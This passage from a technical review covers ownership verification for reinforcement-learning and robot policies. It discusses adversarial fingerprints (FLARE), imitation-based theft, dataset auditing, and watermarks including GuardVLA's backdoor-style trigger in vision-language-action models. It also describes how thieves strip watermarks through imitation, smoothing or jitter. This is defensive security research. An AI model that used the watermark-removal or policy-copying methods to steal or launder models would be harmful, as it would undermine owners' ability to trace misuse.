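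The protection against fraud would be much weaker, because a universal mask tends to produce the same action repeatedly. An accuser who found four widely transferable masks, one for each action, could reuse them to match any target list. A fixed target would help only if some actions had no such mask, and honest owners might then fail to find masks for those actions too. A list of varied actions under a single mask would be harder to fake, but the owner would need to control which states the agent meets, which FLARE deliberately avoids. For game-playing policies, a fixed target could therefore supplement, but not replace, the comparison with new independent policies.

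## Copies learned by imitation and policies running on robots

The altered copies in FLARE's experiments all started from the source policy's weights. A thief who can't get the weights can train a new network to imitate the source policy, using only the states the source receives and the actions it takes. Tekgul and Asokan tried one such attack but obtained no copies that played well, so they left open whether their fingerprints would identify a successful imitation. Other researchers have made good imitated copies, mostly in simpler tasks, but did not test them for fingerprints.

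### How closely imitation can replicate a policy

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) copied CartPole policies from their visible behaviour. The attacker sees the states and chosen actions, but not the action probabilities or how the owner trained the policy. Many of the copies earned the same return as the original. Several of these researchers later designed the watermark hidden in ordinary play.

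The copies also behaved like the source. Chen and colleagues gave a copy and its source the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two policies choose each action with the same frequency. For a PPO source, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states, similar to the result when they compared the source with itself. A policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently.

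Imitation worked far better when the thief used the same type of training algorithm as the owner. A thief can often infer the type from the policy's actions. In CartPole, a classifier correctly identified which of five algorithms had been used for 82% of action sequences. Imitation gives the thief the performance of the owner's policy but takes about as much computation as training a policy from scratch.

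Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024), in *Stealthy Imitation*, assume a thief who can send inputs to a policy and read its outputs, but has no access to the environment and doesn't know what range the inputs should fall in. After 50 million queries, the copies achieved 98% of the source's return in Hopper, 101% in Walker2D (a simulated two-legged walker) and 47% in HalfCheetah. On a simulated robot arm, they achieved about 100% at reaching for a target, 70% at picking up and placing an object, and 21% at sliding an object to a target. In the sliding task, the copy mainly learned to wait, because the arm moves mostly at the start and then waits.

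These percentages measure how well a copy performs, not how often it chooses the source's action.

Owners can easily defend against this attack by making the source policy output random actions for out-of-range inputs. This cut the copies' return to 7% or less of the source's in all three walking and running tasks.

### Whether adversarial states carry over to an imitated copy

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied CartPole policies by imitation from 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observed steps. For each state, they used the copy to compute a small perturbation and checked whether it also changed the original policy's action. The table shows how many times the original's action changed in a 500-step episode.

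| Source | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO | 75 | 113 | 174 |

The perturbations transferred more often when the thief had more observations. With 5,000 observations, the source changed its action in about a third of all steps. The true transfer rate may be higher, because Behzadan and Hsu do not report the number of states in which they found a perturbation that worked on the copy.

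Behzadan and Hsu tested transfer from copy to source, as an attacker would, but a fingerprint has to transfer from source to copy. Xiong and colleagues found with simulated robots that transfer can be very different in the two directions. Behzadan and Hsu also had no independent policy for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether imitation made transfer more likely.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar attack on Pong, with perturbations three times as large as FLARE's. Perturbations succeeded more often when they came from a policy of the source's algorithm type than from policies trained with other algorithms. This is weak evidence that imitation had an effect, because Huang and colleagues had already found that perturbations transfer better between policies that share an algorithm. A fair comparison needs an independent policy trained with the source's algorithm. It also has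 to count matching actions instead of lost return, the measure Inkawhich and colleagues used.

There is good reason to doubt that fingerprints survive imitation. A thief who records ordinary play learns what the source policy does in clean states, but two networks can agree on all of those states and still respond differently to an adversarial mask. Results for image classifiers are mixed. IPGuard detects imitated copies poorly, while universal perturbations detected them well in Peng and colleagues' own tests.

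How the thief collects data could also matter. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, the thief queries the source with artificial states, many of which would never occur in normal operation. A copy trained on those answers may learn more of the source's odd behaviour than one trained only on normal play. An owner could prepare for both kinds of thief by adding imitated copies to FLARE's search, as Lukas and colleagues did for images.

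### Watermarks that the thief never sees

Chen and colleagues also tested whether imitation removes Behzadan and Hsu's watermark, which is placed in a separate environment. They used five states outside CartPole's normal range and watermarked three policies trained with each of A2C, PPO and DQN. For all three algorithms, the imitated copies performed as well as the watermarked policies in ordinary CartPole but failed in the watermark environment.

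This result is unsurprising, because the thief watches only ordinary play, where the watermark's states never occur. A fingerprint's mask changes each pixel only slightly, so the fingerprint state is close to states the thief has seen, and a copy is more likely to inherit the source's response to it. A watermark hidden in ordinary play might also carry over to a copy better, if the thief's recordings include the marked actions.

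### Policies trained on the same recorded data

Two policies can also resemble each other because they learned from the same recordings. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded states, actions and rewards without trying out actions itself. Google and DeepMind have published such datasets, so unrelated developers may well use the same one.

Fingerprinting could lead to false accusations when separate policies are trained on the same stored play. Perturbations transferred readily between two Pong networks that Behzadan and Munir trained this way. FLARE's independent policies learned from their own play, so its results don't cover this case.

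Du, Chen and colleagues, in *ORL-AUDITOR*, designed a test for shared data. It works on one recorded episode at a time:

1. The auditor trains 15 policies on the dataset with different random seeds, along with a critic that estimates the future reward after each action.
2. The auditor gives the states from the episode to these policies and to the suspect, and records their actions.
3. The critic turns each policy's actions into a series of reward estimates. The auditor averages the 15 series and measures how far each policy's series is from this average.
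4. If the suspect's distance is an outlier compared with the other 15, the auditor concludes that the suspect did not learn from the episode. Otherwise, the auditor concludes that it did.

Du and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks and four training methods. They report accuracy above 95% and a false-positive rate below 2.88%. Results were worse in some settings. With one training method on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot, the test wrongly flagged about 12% of cases when it used the default distance measure.

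The test also presumes that the suspect used the data unless its behaviour is clearly different. Du and colleagues set the significance level at 0.01, which limits how often the test clears a policy that did use the data. They describe this as 99% confidence in the verdict, but the level doesn't limit how often the test flags a policy that didn't use the data. A stricter level makes such policies harder to clear, and in the Bipedal Walker setting the share correctly cleared fell by more than 10 percentage points.

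A positive result means that the suspect policy learned from the owner's recordings, not that anyone copied a policy. The data's licence may have allowed this use.

The experiments offer some hope for detecting imitation. Each dataset contained the play of a single trained policy, so a network that learned to reproduce the recorded actions was an imitated copy of that policy. The test identified about 98% to 99% of these copies and almost never flagged networks that had imitated other policies. Imitation therefore passed on recognisable behaviour, even without perturbations. But each source policy produced only one dataset, so the results can't show whether the test would detect a copy trained on different episodes of the same policy.

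### What a verifier needs in the field

FLARE's verifier has to alter what the suspect policy observes. On a robot, this means adding the mask to the camera images before they reach the policy, which probably requires the operator's cooperation or a court order. FLARE also covers only discrete actions, such as joystick commands, while most robot policies output continuous numbers, such as the torque for each motor.

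Three recent methods for robots instead have the owner mark the policy in advance. Amir and colleagues published CoNoCo in December 2025. Sun, Wang and colleagues introduced GuardVLA in May 2026 in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Liu and colleagues published a watermark for the same type of model in June.

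| Method | What the verifier does to the suspect | What the owner does before release | Evidence on imitated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Adds masks to its observations and reads its actions | Nothing | None |
| CoNoCo | Films it or tracks its motion | Replaces its random noise | None |
| GuardVLA | Replaces some of its internal modules | Trains it on marked images | Only for a student that also learned from the source's internal signals |
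| Liu and colleagues' watermark | Records the commands that reach its motors | Replaces its random noise | The watermark disappears |

### A watermark that a camera can read

CoNoCo asks the least of the verifier. It works on policies that choose their actions as

action = μ(o) + Σ(o) · ε

where μ(o) is the policy's average action for observation o, ε is random noise, and Σ(o) controls how far the noise can move the action. Amir and colleagues replace ε with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a secret band of frequencies. Each action has the same probabilities as before, but the noise at one moment is now related to the noise just before it.

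The verifier generates the same noise from the key and compares it with the robot's filmed movements, trying different speeds because the policy's exact clock rate may be unknown. The comparison uses coherency, which works like a correlation at each frequency and runs from 0 to 1. Motors and joints distort the signal between command and movement, but coherency stays the same if the distortion acts as a fixed linear filter. The comparison can therefore work even when the policy commands torques and the camera measures speeds.

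The robot's ordinary movements and camera errors do reduce coherency:

coherency² = q / (q + 1)

where q is the strength of the watermark relative to everything else at that frequency. If they are equally strong, q is 1 and coherency is about 0.71. If the watermark is only a ninth as strong, coherency is about 0.32.

Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on a real wheeled robot in 40 runs of 50 seconds each, using motion capture, and it was among the best of the methods they compared. In simulated tasks, detection was nearly perfect, including from video. Their cameras were stationary and had a clear view, and they expect detection to be harder when the robot is partly hidden. CoNoCo needs a policy that uses random noise, so it would not work on a deterministic one without changes.

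CoNoCo's watermark, like Liu and colleagues', disappears if a thief who has the weights runs the policy with ordinary noise. Amir and colleagues discuss imitation as an attack but do not test it.

### A watermark in the model's random numbers

Liu and colleagues worry that a thief could find CoNoCo's frequency band and filter it out. They tested filtering on a simpler watermark, a set of sine waves added directly to the robot's actions. It reduced detection from 82% to 17% of runs on one model and from 95% to 18% on another. CoNoCo's shaped noise may be harder to find than sine waves. Amir and colleagues also report that jamming CoNoCo's band either failed to hide the watermark or damaged the robot's performance.

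The watermark from Liu and colleagues enters at an earlier stage. Their models start from a list of random numbers z and turn it into a short sequence of movements. In some of these sequences, the owner replaces z with

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

where r is a list generated from the secret key and β sets the watermark's strength. Both z and r follow the standard bell curve, with a variance of 1. The variance of z′ is (1 − β²) + β² = 1, so the mixture follows the same curve and looks like ordinary randomness to anyone without the key. In the experiments β was 1, which means that r replaced z entirely in up to five sequences per run.

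The verifier records the commands that reach the motors, which may be only 7 of the model's 32 output channels. It then uses the owner's model to search for random numbers that would have produced those commands from the same observations. It compares the numbers it finds with r and with the lists from 32 decoy keys.

One run was often not enough for reliable detection, with an AUC as low as 0.85. The separation between marked and unmarked policies grows with the square root of the number of runs, so 16 runs increase it fourfold, from about 1.5 standard deviations at an AUC of 0.85 to about 6. This explains how a weak signal could lead to the perfect detection that Liu and colleagues report for 16 runs. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate was 2.4% in one of their four settings.

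A reseller can still defeat the watermark without access to the weights. In the most vulnerable setting, strong smoothing or added jitter reduced detection below 20%, even with 64 runs, while the robot still completed its tasks.

Imitation removed the watermark. When Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the marked models' actions, the AUC fell to 0.504 for one model and 0.508 for the other, which is chance level. The new network draws its own random numbers, and the marked model's random numbers left no repeated pattern for it to learn. CoNoCo's watermark would probably disappear for the same reason.

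Liu and colleagues also tried a watermark designed for imitated copies to learn. It picked a bias from a small table according to the robot's current state, so the same state always pushed the movement in the same direction. Imitated copies inherited some of it, with a detection AUC between 0.74 and 0.87. But the random numbers no longer exactly followed the normal distribution, which makes the watermark easier to discover, and a small table allows far fewer keys.

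A fingerprint might avoid this trade-off because it relies on the source's response to a given state, which a thief tries to imitate, and leaves no trace in ordinary play. But it would help only if the copy also learned the source's responses to masked states.

### A hidden trigger inside the model

GuardVLA puts its watermark in the model's weights. The owner hides a six-bit message in the training images as a faint pattern and still trains the model to perform the correct actions. The robot therefore learns its tasks as usual, but the training leaves a trace in how the network processes images.

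To read this trace, the owner trains two modules to distinguish the marked model from a clean one and from one trained with random messages. One module replaces the part that passes image information to the language model, and the other replaces the part that produces actions. When the verifier swaps them into a suspect model, the model's output changes from robot actions to a probability that it carries the watermark.

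Sun and colleagues write that marked models scored above 99.9% and unmarked ones below 0.1%, though their detailed results include marked models as low as 99.72% and unmarked ones as high as 0.60%. The gap is still wide. The score stayed close to 100% when they fine-tuned a marked model on new tasks or reduced its weights to 4-bit precision.

The number of clean models tested matters more than the size of the gap in scores. When Sun and colleagues trained only the module that replaces the action output, a clean model from another source scored 98%, which would have been a false accusation. Adding the other module reduced the score to 0.01%, but a test on a few clean models can't establish how often the method would accuse innocent developers.

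The watermark also survived distillation, in which a student network learns from the marked model. The student scored 100% and completed 93.2% of its tasks, compared with 96.8% for the original. However, the student learned from the original's internal signals as well as its actions. A thief who can only watch the robot doesn't have those signals, so this experiment does not show that the watermark would survive that kind of imitation.

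GuardVLA's verifier needs much deeper access than FLARE's. The suspect's provider must let the verifier connect the new modules to the model's internal parts, though it doesn't have to hand over all the weights. A dishonest provider could refuse or connect the modules to a different model.

Sun and colleagues argue that fingerprints suit these models poorly, because different policies often complete the same task with very similar movements. This is a strong objection to comparing ordinary behaviour, but a weaker one to adversarial fingerprints, which use states chosen to make similar policies respond differently.

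### Measuring agreement between continuous actions

Counting exact matches doesn't work for motor commands, because even a lightly retrained copy rarely outputs the same number as its source. Tekgul and Asokan suggest that the method could be extended to continuous actions by measuring agreement differently.

The simplest way would be to allow a tolerance. The verifier would count a match on a perturbed state whenever

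‖π_S(s + r) − π_j(s + r)‖ ≤ τ

where π_S is the source, π_j is the suspect, and τ is the largest difference allowed. Here is an invented example for one motor, with commands between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.

| Policy | Clean command | Perturbed command | Difference from perturbed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.20 | 0.70 | – |
| Retrained copy | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Independent policy | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

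The copy matches and the independent policy doesn't. But if the mask had moved the source's command only from 0.20 to 0.27, the independent policy would have matched too, with a difference of 0.04. The owner should therefore keep only masks that move the source's command by much more than the tolerance. This requirement would replace the fooling rate.

Continuous actions could make each match stronger evidence. If an independent policy had a 50% chance of matching on each of seven motors, and matches on different motors were unrelated, it would match on all seven less than 1% of the time. Real joints move together, so the chance would be higher, and the owner would have to measure it on independent policies. For policies that add random noise, the verifier could compare average commands or use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as the watermark in ordinary play does.

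Nobody appears to have tested such a fingerprint on a robot. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* showed that universal perturbations can disrupt robot policies, so it should be possible to find masks that affect the source policy. It is less clear that these masks would not affect independent policies too. A robot that must balance may allow only a narrow range of commands, so competent policies might react to a mask in similar ways.

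The test could also be dangerous. At the roughly 20 actions per second in Amir and colleagues' experiments, FLARE's window of 40 states would disturb a robot for about two seconds, long enough for a legged robot to fall. A verifier could avoid this by testing the policy in simulation or by feeding it recorded camera images with the motors disconnected, but both need more access than filming the robot from a distance.
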